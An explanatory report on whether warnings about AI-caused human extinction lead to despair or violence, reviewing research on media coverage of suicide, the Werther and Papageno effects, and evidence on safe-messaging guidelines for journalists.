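# Warning about extinction by AI without causing despair or violence: what the evidence shows

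## Why extinction warnings raise a question of harm

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all people. Scientists, company executives and campaigners have given such warnings for years, usually to win support for safety research, regulation or slower development. The warnings may also do harm by leaving some listeners without hope or moving a few towards attacks on the people who build AI.

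Warnings about extinction by AI could harm people whether or not they are true, so arguments about what AI will do cannot settle how the warnings affect people. Most of the relevant research is about news reports of suicide, coverage of mass shootings, and frightening messages about health or climate. How far those findings apply to warnings about AI depends on what the warnings contain and who hears them.

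### Who warns, and of what

The best-known extinction warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

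The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to express and to let experts see how many of their peers shared it. It helped that the statement was short. It gives no date, probability or culprit, and the word "mitigating" implies that people can do something. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, cited countries' cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as a precedent and said AI needed the same effort.

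The warnings of September 2026 were different. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

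Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". They were all talking about future systems and, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) pointed out, none of them was calling today's AI an imminent threat of that kind.

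Experts had given such numbers before. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. Hinton had already spoken of a 10% to 20% chance.

Coxon's warning reached a new audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that it drew more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He suggests that growing opposition to data centres through 2026 had made the public more receptive. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep encountering it.

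These figures count views, and one person can account for several. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported them as 100 million "people", which a view count cannot establish. Coxon also wrote a thread of several posts, and the copy of the post with the "kill us all" sentence in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views. The larger figure probably belongs to the thread's first post. Television and newspapers then carried the claim to people who never saw it on X, so the total audience could be smaller or larger than the 100 million reported.

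Critics objected to the wave of extinction warnings for different reasons. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product's power. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story on a credulous press. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears people who misuse AI far more than AI itself.

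A commentator in Fortune (2026) made the complaint most relevant to the question of harm, that Coxon offered no documents and proposed no legislation. People who learn of a danger but not of anything they can do about it have some reason to feel helpless. Coxon's one request was that researchers at AI companies speak up for different conditions, but very few of his readers work at an AI company.

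### Despair and violence

In this report, a harmful response means despair or violence that follows a message. Despair covers hopelessness, suicidal thinking and suicide. Violence covers threats, attacks and approval of attacks. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland, or contact a doctor or local emergency service elsewhere.

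Believing the warning is not itself a harmful response, and it often seems to lead to very little. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters expected extinction and ranked other issues higher. If belief does lead to despair or violence, something else must also be involved.

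Warnings probably lead to despair and violence in different ways. On most accounts, despair comes from expecting things to go badly and feeling unable to change them. A person who attacks someone else needs someone to blame, and needs to think that violence is justified or would work. Coxon's thread and the replies to it contained material that could contribute to both. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan could weaken hope, and Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" could encourage blame.

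A change of wording might reduce despair but increase support for violence. For example, telling readers that a handful of executives could stop the AI race tomorrow may make them feel less helpless, but it also tells angry readers whom to blame. Testing this hypothesis requires a study that measures both anxiety and support for violence.

Despair and violence may also share a cause. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that promoting AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation, and that this feeds extremism. Enthusiasts who say nobody can stop AI may therefore cause some of the harm that people attribute to those who warn against it.

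Clinical reports describe a similarly wide range of sources of anxiety about AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that more people are bringing worries about AI to therapy. She describes worry about a future with AI in every part of life, and extinction is only one such fear.

### Warnings and reports of acts

Arguments about harmful messages tend not to distinguish warnings about AI, such as the 2023 statement or Hubinger's estimate, from reports that somebody who feared AI died by suicide or attacked someone. Such a report describes a person, a motive, a place and often a method, and a reader in a similar state of mind may identify with that person and copy the act. A warning describes no suicide or attack for the reader to copy.

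The best-known research on dangerous media coverage is about copying. Researchers speak of contagion, or imitation, when an act becomes more common because people have seen or read about others doing it. The standard example is the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. These findings apply directly to news stories about a death or an attack linked to fear of AI, but only by analogy to an extinction warning. If a warning drives someone to despair, it does so by changing what that person expects of the future.

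Contagion also differs from the cascade that Lichtenberg describes, because contagion spreads an act rather than a belief. Millions of people can come to believe that AI is dangerous without any of them imitating a harmful act.

Some texts both warn of the danger and report an act. A news story about an attack may repeat the attacker's fears at length, and a campaigner may mention a suicide to show how serious the danger is. In both cases the part about the act needs the care that journalists already take with suicide. Coxon's thread was also a mixed text, since it reported his resignation and invited others to follow his example. The resignation was lawful and hurt nobody, and imitation of such acts can be useful to a campaigner.

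Framing means choosing what to stress, and in what language, without changing the underlying claim. "A chance above 10% that AI kills everyone" and "a chance below 90% that it does not" are two frames for the same estimate. Adding a date changes the claim. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) makes this point about Coxon, who wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030. People who repeat his sentence without the "could" announce a deadline he did not set. A listener who despairs at that deadline is responding to something Coxon never wrote, so a fair test of his warning has to use his own words.

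### What different kinds of study can show

Suicide and political violence are rare, which limits every method of studying them. The base rate is how often an event happens in a population before any message reaches it. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is roughly the rate in many countries, and that 100 million people read a warning. Even if the warning had no effect, about 10,000 of them would die by suicide in the following year, or roughly 190 a week, and some of those people would have talked about AI.

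A case report is a detailed account of one person, and it can establish that the person feared AI, what they had read and what happened next. The Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes one such case, the alleged attack of April 2026 on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The accused has pleaded not guilty. Such cases can suggest how a harm might come about, but they cannot show how often it happens or whether the person would have acted anyway.

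Surveys cover whole populations, but they mostly measure attitudes, and their results are sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Four months earlier, Jain's September wave found that 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be concerned that it was possible, so the two figures don't show that concern rose between the surveys.

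Polls that repeat the same question provide better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These figures don't show what caused the rise. Ordinary polls are also too small to provide much evidence about violence. If one reader in ten million became violent, 100 million readers would include ten attackers, but a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include none.

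Randomised experiments are the best way to find causes. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in what they read. If one group then feels more hopeless, the message is the likely reason. The method works well for studying framing because researchers can change the wording while keeping the claim the same.

Experiments can't directly show whether a warning causes a small rise in suicides, because suicide is too rare. Suppose a warning raised the suicide rate from 10 to 11 per 100,000 a year. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group would need about 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That is about 16.5 million people in each group, followed for a year. No experiment approaches that size, and no ethics board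 would allow researchers to wait for deaths. Researchers instead measure moods, intentions and opinions, usually within minutes, and then have to argue that these predict behaviour months later. Yet in an audience of 100 million, the same rise would mean 1,000 more deaths in a year.

To study the deaths themselves, researchers use time series, which are weekly or monthly counts of an event, and look for a change after a message appears. Most of these studies are ecological, meaning they compare rates in whole populations without knowing which individuals saw the message. Their advantage is the large number of people they cover. In a country of 300 million people with the rate assumed above, about 580 people die by suicide in an average week. Chance alone can move that count by nearly 50 either way, so a one-week rise of less than about 8% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

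Timing is the other difficulty. Coxon's thread came within days of public alarm from OpenAI's leaders, and shortly before an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace their work. Fear for jobs and anger about data centres were also high in those weeks. A rise in deaths that month could have come from any of these, or from none. Researchers who study news reports of suicide can reduce the problem by pooling many stories published on different dates. But the warnings of September 2026 came almost together and reached the whole country at once, leaving no unexposed population for comparison.

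## What happens to suicide rates after media coverage of suicide

In 1974, the American sociologist David Phillips showed that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about a suicide. This was the first evidence for what he called the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who dies by suicide. The novel's publication reportedly led to imitation across Europe.

Phillips was contradicting Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist whose book *Suicide* (1897) shaped the study of suicide. Durkheim accepted that some people imitate suicides, but he thought they were too few to change a society's suicide rate. As Domaradzki (2021) recounts in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, he therefore saw no use in stopping newspapers from printing suicide stories. Others had long thought it would help, and in 1841 the British epidemiologist William Farr called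 for an end to dramatic accounts of suicide.

Phillips also popularized the word "contagion", which has caused some confusion. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that about a fifth used the word to mean only that several suicides had happened close together. Treating such a cluster as proof of contagion is circular, and a badly run institution or a local economic crisis can produce a cluster without any imitation. Phillips's method is a better test because local conditions seldom determine when a national newspaper reports a death.

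He used the medical comparison to raise questions. One was how much time passes between a story and the deaths that follow, and Cheng and colleagues found answers ranging from three days to a month. Another was whether frequent exposure to minor stories might make people resistant or just bored, but Cheng and colleagues found no research on that.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

By 2020 there were well over a hundred studies, and counts of their results differed. Of the 98 original studies in Domaradzki's review, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect after newspaper strikes or new reporting rules. In an earlier count by the sociologist Steven Stack, only 36% of 55 studies found a rise in suicides. Such counts weight weak and strong studies equally and don't show how large the effect is.

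A meta-analysis gives better evidence because it combines the measurements themselves. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) covers 31 studies that counted suicides before and after media reports of real deaths and followed the counts for no more than two months. The data run from 1947 to 2016, and the main results come from the 20 studies with the lower risk of bias. Each study supplied a rate ratio, the number of suicides after the coverage divided by the number expected without it.

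Suicide rates rose by 13% after media reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, according to pooled results from 14 studies, which typically followed deaths for 28 days. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) was 8% to 18%. When reports named the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30%, with an interval of 18% to 44%, based on 11 studies.

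In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise means about 130 more deaths in the month after the news, with an interval of 80 to 180. Gunnell and Biddle (2020), in *Suicide and the media*, made the same calculation for the United Kingdom, which had 542 suicides a month, and estimated about 70 more deaths.

The 30% increase applies only to deaths by the reported method. If 300 of the 1,000 people had used that method, 90 more would now do so, but some of the 90 might otherwise have died by another method. Such switching cannot be the whole explanation, because it would leave the total unchanged, and the total rose. Switching can also add deaths when the new method is more lethal. Gunnell and Biddle point out that people who survive an attempt can get treatment, and people who use a more lethal method are less likely to survive.

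The estimated effect of general reporting, meaning any article about suicide, was close to zero. Across five studies, suicides rose by 0.2% after newspapers printed one more article, usually measured by the next day, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. This is less reassuring than it appears because, if the effects of separate articles compound, 50 extra articles could mean anything from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. The searches also included very different articles, so a graphic account of a death counted the same as a feature about a helpline. Gunnell and Biddle cite an American study of suicide clusters among teenagers that found a higher risk after front-page stories, detailed accounts and descriptions of the method.

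The 13% estimate is probably somewhat too high. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the American actor Robin Williams, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of them, the estimated rise was 10%. It was also 10% when they added the studies with a serious risk of bias. A statistical test suggested that studies with results near zero were missing, possibly because researchers had not published them.

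The results also varied a great deal. The average rise was 8% in studies that covered several celebrities and 17% in studies of just one. Researchers who study a single death tend to choose a very famous person, which may explain the difference. They may also choose a case because they have already noticed a rise, which would exaggerate the average. An estimate of 10% or a little less seems safer, and would still mean up to 100 more deaths in a country with 1,000 suicides a month.

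### Fame, volume and wording

The harder objection is that a rise in suicides after a celebrity's death could come from public grief and not from the coverage, because a much-loved celebrity's death brings more of both.

*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) compared daily suicides in South Korea before and after 13 widely reported celebrity suicides between 2005 and 2018, allowing for season, weather, unemployment and share prices. South Korea has the highest suicide rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over the ten days after a celebrity suicide, suicides were 19% higher than expected. There was no rise after the deaths of ten celebrities from illness or accidents, even though one of them, a singer, was the subject of 9,505 articles, more than any of the 11 entertainers in the suicide group. Grief and heavy coverage are therefore not enough to produce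 a rise. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the news of a suicide itself from the effect of how journalists reported it, and advice on wording depends on that difference.

The Korean data also help test a doubt in the spirit of Durkheim's, that coverage only hastens deaths that would have happened a few weeks later. If so, suicides should fall below normal after the initial rise. Ha and Yang found an average rise of 17% over 20 days and 14% over 40. With about 37 suicides a day in the country, that comes to roughly 70 extra deaths in the first ten days and 210 by the fortieth. The effect faded, but suicides did not fall below normal in that time. Most studies stop at two months, so a later drop remains possible.

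More media coverage of a suicide seems to be followed by more deaths. Ha and Yang cite earlier work by Fu and Chan, who used weekly Korean figures and found larger rises after the celebrity suicides that the media covered most. Ha and Yang also note that in some cases the rise lasted beyond the first ten days. Harm from coverage would produce this pattern, but so would the celebrities' fame, because the best-known people get the most articles.

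Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)*, studied the deaths of three young singers, one in December 2017 and two in the autumn of 2019. They report peak weekly rises in suicides of 21%, 30% and 28%. The 30% needs a correction because it comes from the tenth week after the October 2019 death, which almost entirely overlaps the fourth week after the November death, when the 28% peak occurred. Between those two deaths, the largest weekly rise was about 18%. Suicides rose most among young people, roughly doubling among those aged 10 to 29 in the week after the October death.

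An earlier Korean study found a 73% rise in suicides in the first week after an actress's death in 2008. In 2019, 99.6% of Korean reports on the two singers' deaths left out the method, while in 2005 only a third of articles followed the reporting guidelines. The smaller rises fit the idea that careful reporting saves lives, but they might equally reflect differences between the people who died or other changes in the country over a decade.

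*Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) sorted 6,367 articles about suicide that circulated in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. It classed 2,882 as harmful because they described a celebrity's suicide, or anyone else's together with the method. It classed 355 as protective because they offered content such as a message of hope or a source of help and described no suicide or attempt. The researchers compared the city's suicides in the week before each article with those in the four weeks after it. Deaths rose or levelled off after the harmful articles, declined after the protective ones and barely changed after the rest.

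That pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants to write carefully, but the study design is weak. About two harmful articles appeared each day, so nearly every week in Toronto came soon after several of them, and the same deaths could follow both harmful and protective articles. The analysis treated each article as a separate event, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Protective articles also became more common, rising from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, so other changes in the city over those years could have affected the comparison. The researchers also had to infer each article's story from a checklist of its contents, because nobody had coded the stories themselves.

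Estimates of the rise in suicides after Robin Williams's suicide in August 2014 differ between countries. In the United States there were 1,841 more suicides than expected over the following five months, a rise of almost 10%, and researchers found similar rises in Canada and Australia. In *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) applied the same kind of analysis and found 2,051 suicides where they expected 1,949. That excess of about 5% was within ordinary variation, so the figures are consistent with no effect or with an effect half the size of the American one.

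Pitman and colleagues suggest that Williams was less popular in Britain, where one of his best-known films earned 55 cents per head, compared with 84 cents in North America. They also consider whether British newspapers were more restrained, but British journalists criticised their colleagues' coverage at the time, and nobody had measured the quality of that coverage. Canada and Australia had worked to improve their reporting, and suicides still rose there. The case therefore gives little evidence that better wording protected the British.

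### Stories of people who came through a crisis

Stories about people who survive a suicidal crisis might lower the number of suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up his plan to die after three boys talk to him. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and others introduced the term in a 2010 observational study of news reports. Suicides rose after reports that stressed suicidal acts, death and hopelessness, and fell slightly after reports about people who had contemplated suicide and got through it.

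Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, gathered eight randomised trials. Some participants read or watched a story of recovery while others got something unrelated to suicide, and the researchers then measured suicidal thoughts. Four trials showed no clear benefit on their own. The main analysis pooled six trials and included only participants who were already vulnerable, 569 of whom gave follow-up answers.

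People who received the recovery story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal thoughts (interval 0.04 to 0.39). The average person in the story group had fewer such thoughts than about 59% of the comparison group. The benefit is small, and the trials measured it for four weeks at most. Four trials that asked vulnerable people about seeking help found no clear difference.

Some people respond differently from the average. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021, *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*) gave 172 patients, nearly all in hospital, either an interview with someone who had called a crisis line and recovered or an article about an environmental campaign. Among the 99 patients with mood disorders such as depression, suicidal thoughts had fallen slightly a week later. Among the 73 with other diagnoses, they rose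 slightly at first. Mood worsened briefly in those who read the interview. The groups were small and the patients' diagnoses varied, so the increase may not be real, but a hopeful story evidently does not suit every reader.

*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 299 people aged 14 to 19 watched a video of a 17-year-old boy describing either his recovery from a suicidal crisis or his healthy diet. Right after the recovery video, suicidal thoughts were lower by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Four weeks later the gap was still 0.09 points, but the estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant. Favourable attitudes to suicide also fell, and that change lasted.

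*Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports that researchers have tested recovery stories in newspaper articles, films, documentaries, public service announcements, websites and online videos. Results vary by video. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* describes a study in which a music video made Australian men more willing to seek help, but a clip of a man learning table tennis did too, so the increase alone does not show that the music video was effective.

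Trials of this size are too small to measure effects on deaths, so the best evidence on deaths comes from a study of a song. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a track named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988), about a caller who wants to die and finds help. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song got the most attention, around its release and two televised award shows. Over those days the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, with an interval from 36 to 453 deaths.

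The extra calls are well established, but the fall in suicides is less certain. None of the three events showed a clear fall when the researchers examined it separately, and the combined fall was no longer significant once they added two smaller bursts of attention. The estimates also work out to one fewer death for every 40 extra calls, which seems a large effect for the calls alone. If the fall was real, the song probably also helped people who never called.

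*Association of 7 million tweets featuring suicide related content* analyzed American tweets and found that days with more posts about prevention had more calls to the Suicide Prevention Lifeline and fewer suicides. Suicides were higher on days with more suicide-related posts of all kinds.

### Three explanations for imitation

Most researchers explain imitation by identification, normalisation or knowledge of a method. Identification means that readers see themselves in the person who died, or admire that person. The evidence for it is fairly good. The 2020 meta-analysis found that suicides rose by 17% after the suicides of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities. In South Korea, both women and men reacted more strongly to the suicide of a celebrity of their own sex. In the Austrian trial with teenagers, those who identified more with the boy benefited more from his story.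 The researchers could not assign people to identify with him, though, so some other difference between the viewers may be responsible.

Normalisation means that repeated coverage makes suicide look like an accepted way of dealing with trouble. This is harder to test with death counts, because identification would raise them too. The teenagers' lasting change of attitude at least shows that a story can make suicide seem less acceptable. The evidence is most specific for knowledge of a method, since deaths by the method that reports had named rose by 30%.

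All three could apply to a news story about someone who feared AI and died by suicide. If the person was not famous, such a story probably has a small effect on average, but a prominent report that described the method would have the features that did the most harm in other cases. The World Health Organization's advice to journalists already covers such reports.

A warning about extinction is more likely to endanger readers by making them lose hope than by prompting imitation, because it doesn't describe a suicide. Hopelessness is a known risk factor for suicide.

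Researchers have compared coverage by the fame, sex and occupation of the person who died, the number of articles, the naming of a method, and whether the story ended in death or recovery. None of these studies compared messages by how bleak they were about the future of the world. At most, they noted whether reports dwelt on hopelessness or made a suicide seem inevitable, and that hopelessness concerned one person's life. A reader who thinks everyone may die within ten years has a different reason for despair, and a story about someone who recovered from a private crisis may not relieve it.

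## Guidelines for writing about suicide and whether they work

Health organisations have turned the research on imitation into rules for writers, known as safe-messaging guidelines. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the most widely used set. It issued the first version in 2000 and has revised it three times with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, most recently as *Preventing suicide* (2023). WHO's guidelines have no legal force, but some countries have copied parts of such guidelines into their press codes.

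### The 14 recommendations

Four of the recommendations aim to stop readers copying the act. WHO asks journalists to leave out the method and the place, to avoid pictures, recordings and links, and to keep the story away from the top of the news and not repeat it unnecessarily. WHO worries most about the method, especially an unusual one, because a report can introduce it to people who had never thought of it. If an editor decides that the method must appear, WHO advises mentioning it once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. It advises against pictures because vulnerable readers may remember an image much later, during a crisis of their own.

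Four more guidelines are meant to avoid glamorising suicide. Journalists should take particular care when reporting celebrity suicides, and write more about the person's life and the people left behind than about the death. They should avoid language that romanticises suicide or makes it seem normal or a solution to problems. For example, WHO prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic". Headlines should be sober and usually leave out the word "suicide". Journalists should not publish the contents of suicide notes.

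WHO advises journalists not to attribute a suicide to a single cause, because suicide always has several. It is also concerned that readers with the same trouble will identify with the person who died. A report that someone died by suicide because of fear of AI would break this guideline even if the fear was real.

WHO recommends countering hopelessness with stories about people who coped with hardship or suicidal thoughts, the kind of story behind the Papageno effect. These stories should not make the people seem heroic, because a reader in crisis may feel unable to match them. WHO also recommends that journalists give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention and name only a few good sources of help, because a long list can overwhelm people. It advises against articles that set myths beside facts, since readers tend to remember the myths.

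The remaining two recommendations are that reporters take care when interviewing bereaved relatives or people who have been suicidal, and that news organisations recognise that the work can distress their staff.

### Changes in what journalists write

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after a guideline's release. Fourteen measured article quality and three counted suicides, including two that did both.

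For each recommendation, the researchers divided the share of articles that followed it after the release by the share that followed it before. A ratio of 1.33 means the share rose by a third, for example from 60% to 80%. There are 13 results because no study had looked at the wellbeing of journalists.

| What the articles did | Studies | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30–1.88) |
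| Left out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15–1.53) |
| Avoided a single-cause explanation | 10 | 1.16 (1.02–1.33) |
| Gave sources of help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92–13.10) |
| Told a story of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83–5.03) |
| Took care over a celebrity's suicide | 5 | 1.79 (0.82–3.91) |
| Left out the place | 7 | 1.12 (0.90–1.38) |
| Avoided sensational or romantic language | 11 | 1.12 (0.98–1.29) |
| Had a sober headline | 12 | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |
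| Took care over interviews | 5 | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| Avoided pictures, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |
| Avoided prominence and repetition | 6 | 0.98 (0.78–1.12) |
| Left out details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93–1.00) |

Only the first three rows show a clear improvement. Leaving out the method is probably the most valuable of these, because deaths by a method rose 30% after reports of a celebrity's suicide named it. The result for single-cause explanations is the least secure, because small studies with disappointing findings may be missing. Giving sources of help has the largest ratio and the widest interval. Very few articles gave any before the guidelines, so a modest change could multiply the share several times.

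None of this proves that the guidelines caused the improvements, since journalism may have been changing anyway. In one South Korean study, the later articles appeared more than eight years after the guideline. But the gains in factual accuracy and in leaving out the location of the suicide looked larger in studies that measured articles right after the guidelines were released, which would fit an effect that fades.

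Most journalists can also ignore a guideline that has existed for years. In *Online media reporting of suicides*, Utterson, Daoud and Dutta (2017) checked 229 British online articles from November 2014 against the advice of the charity Samaritans. Of these articles, 199 broke at least one rule, and more than two thirds of the 229 gave no source of help.

### The Vienna subway

The most striking evidence that guidelines might save lives comes from Vienna, where subway suicides rose steeply from 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and began talks with the press, and editors agreed to stop reporting the cases. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, found that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of that year and stayed down for five years. Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies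 for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, count 19 in the first half of 1987 and 3 in the second, a fall of 84%. Some accounts include attempts as well as deaths, so the number of deaths may be smaller.

The numbers would probably have dropped somewhat in any case, because people tend to act on a problem when it is at its worst, and an exceptionally bad half-year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Niederkrotenthaler's *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* reports 185 suicides and 107 attempts on the Vienna subway between 1979 and 2009, or about five per half-year combined, so 19 was far above normal. However, that average includes the quiet years after the agreement, so it probably understates what was normal before. A return to normal also would not easily explain why the count fell so suddenly and then stayed low.

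Belur and colleagues describe another case that shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Two studies of blue lights at Japanese railway stations reported that suicides fell by 75% and 84%, almost exactly the Vienna figures. Other researchers then looked only at the hours and places where the lights could have had an effect and found no significant change.

WHO adds that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. This makes it less likely that people had switched to other methods, but fewer subway suicides can't account for the whole fall, because the city had several hundred suicides a year and at most a few dozen were on the subway. More careful reporting of other suicides may have contributed, as may changes unrelated to the press.

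The national figures are better evidence of cause and effect. After the guidelines, Austria had about 81 fewer suicides a year than expected (interval 13 to 149), and the fall was greatest in the regions where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. A general improvement in Austrian life would not obviously produce that regional pattern.

Even if the guidelines prevented deaths on the subway, the case provides little evidence about wording. Editors in Vienna stopped covering these suicides, whereas most guidelines ask journalists to change how they cover suicide.

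### Two evaluations in Canada

Canadian researchers have twice studied what happens when journalists receive better advice on reporting suicide. *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* covers 988 articles published between 2002 and 2015, before and after the Canadian Psychiatric Association released guidelines in 2009. Ten potentially harmful features became rarer, including descriptions of the method, and messages of hope became four times as common. The number of suicides in Ontario did not change. The researchers suggest that the association may not have done enough to spread the guidelines.

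In 2014 a group of Canadian journalists released their own guidelines, called Mindset. The first edition denied that coverage leads to imitation and encouraged reporters to cover suicides as they would murders. Suicide researchers responded from late 2015 with forums, conference sessions and a new version of the psychiatrists' guidelines. The two groups gradually came together, and one of Mindset's main authors helped to write the psychiatrists' new version.

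*Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from large news outlets read in Toronto, 450 from the six years before this campaign and 218 from the three years after its main activities. The share that mentioned the method fell from 53% to 18%, and the share with a photograph of the person who had died fell from 17% to under 1%. Articles that listed local sources of help rose from 1% to 28%, and those that explained the warning signs rose from 1% to 35%. But the share with simplistic explanations also rose, from 9% to 21%.

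Greater Toronto averaged 70 suicides a month in the earlier period and 62 in the later one. In a model that adjusted for unemployment, prices and population, the fall was 5.4 deaths a month, which was not statistically significant by the usual standards. The data were consistent with anything from about 12 fewer deaths a month to one more. The COVID-19 pandemic also began during the later period and could have raised or lowered the count.

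Sinyor and colleagues think the campaign may have had little effect on deaths because the coverage still told the same overall story. They classified 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021 and found that 55% were about a death or an attempt, while fewer than 4% told a story of survival. A journalist can leave out the method, add a helpline number and still write a story whose only outcome is death. They compare this to a hypothetical in which most coverage of COVID-19 described deaths and only about a tenth told readers that vaccines could help them survive.

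This is a serious criticism of guidelines that work as checklists, but the Canadian study did not test it. The researchers measured the overall story only in the later years, so they cannot show that it stayed the same. They also had no comparison city where newspapers had switched to stories of survival. The evidence that such stories help comes from other research, which found small effects.

### Why better articles may not show up as fewer deaths

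Scotti Requena and colleagues combined the Austrian study with the two Canadian ones. The suicide rate after the guidelines was 0.97 times the rate before, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, so the result is consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The three results differed by far more than chance would produce, so their average is a poor guide to any one country. The calculation compares plain yearly rates for up to 18 years after a guideline, so anything else that changed a country's suicide rate in that time also affects the result.

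Three studies were unlikely to detect an effect of the probable size. If one celebrity suicide a year received heavy coverage and suicides then ran 10% higher for a month, the extra deaths would make up about 0.8% of the year's total. Guidelines that prevented all of them would lower the annual rate by less than 1%, and real guidelines would achieve less.

Supporters of guidelines have also estimated how many deaths they prevent. The University of Toronto's *Medicine Faculty Help Draft Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* puts the number at more than 40 a year in Canada, about 1% of the country's suicides. Sinyor and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100 over five years in Australia. The estimate of 81 a year in Austria is closer to 5% of that country's suicides. The Austrian campaign may have been unusually effective, or part of the fall may have had other causes.

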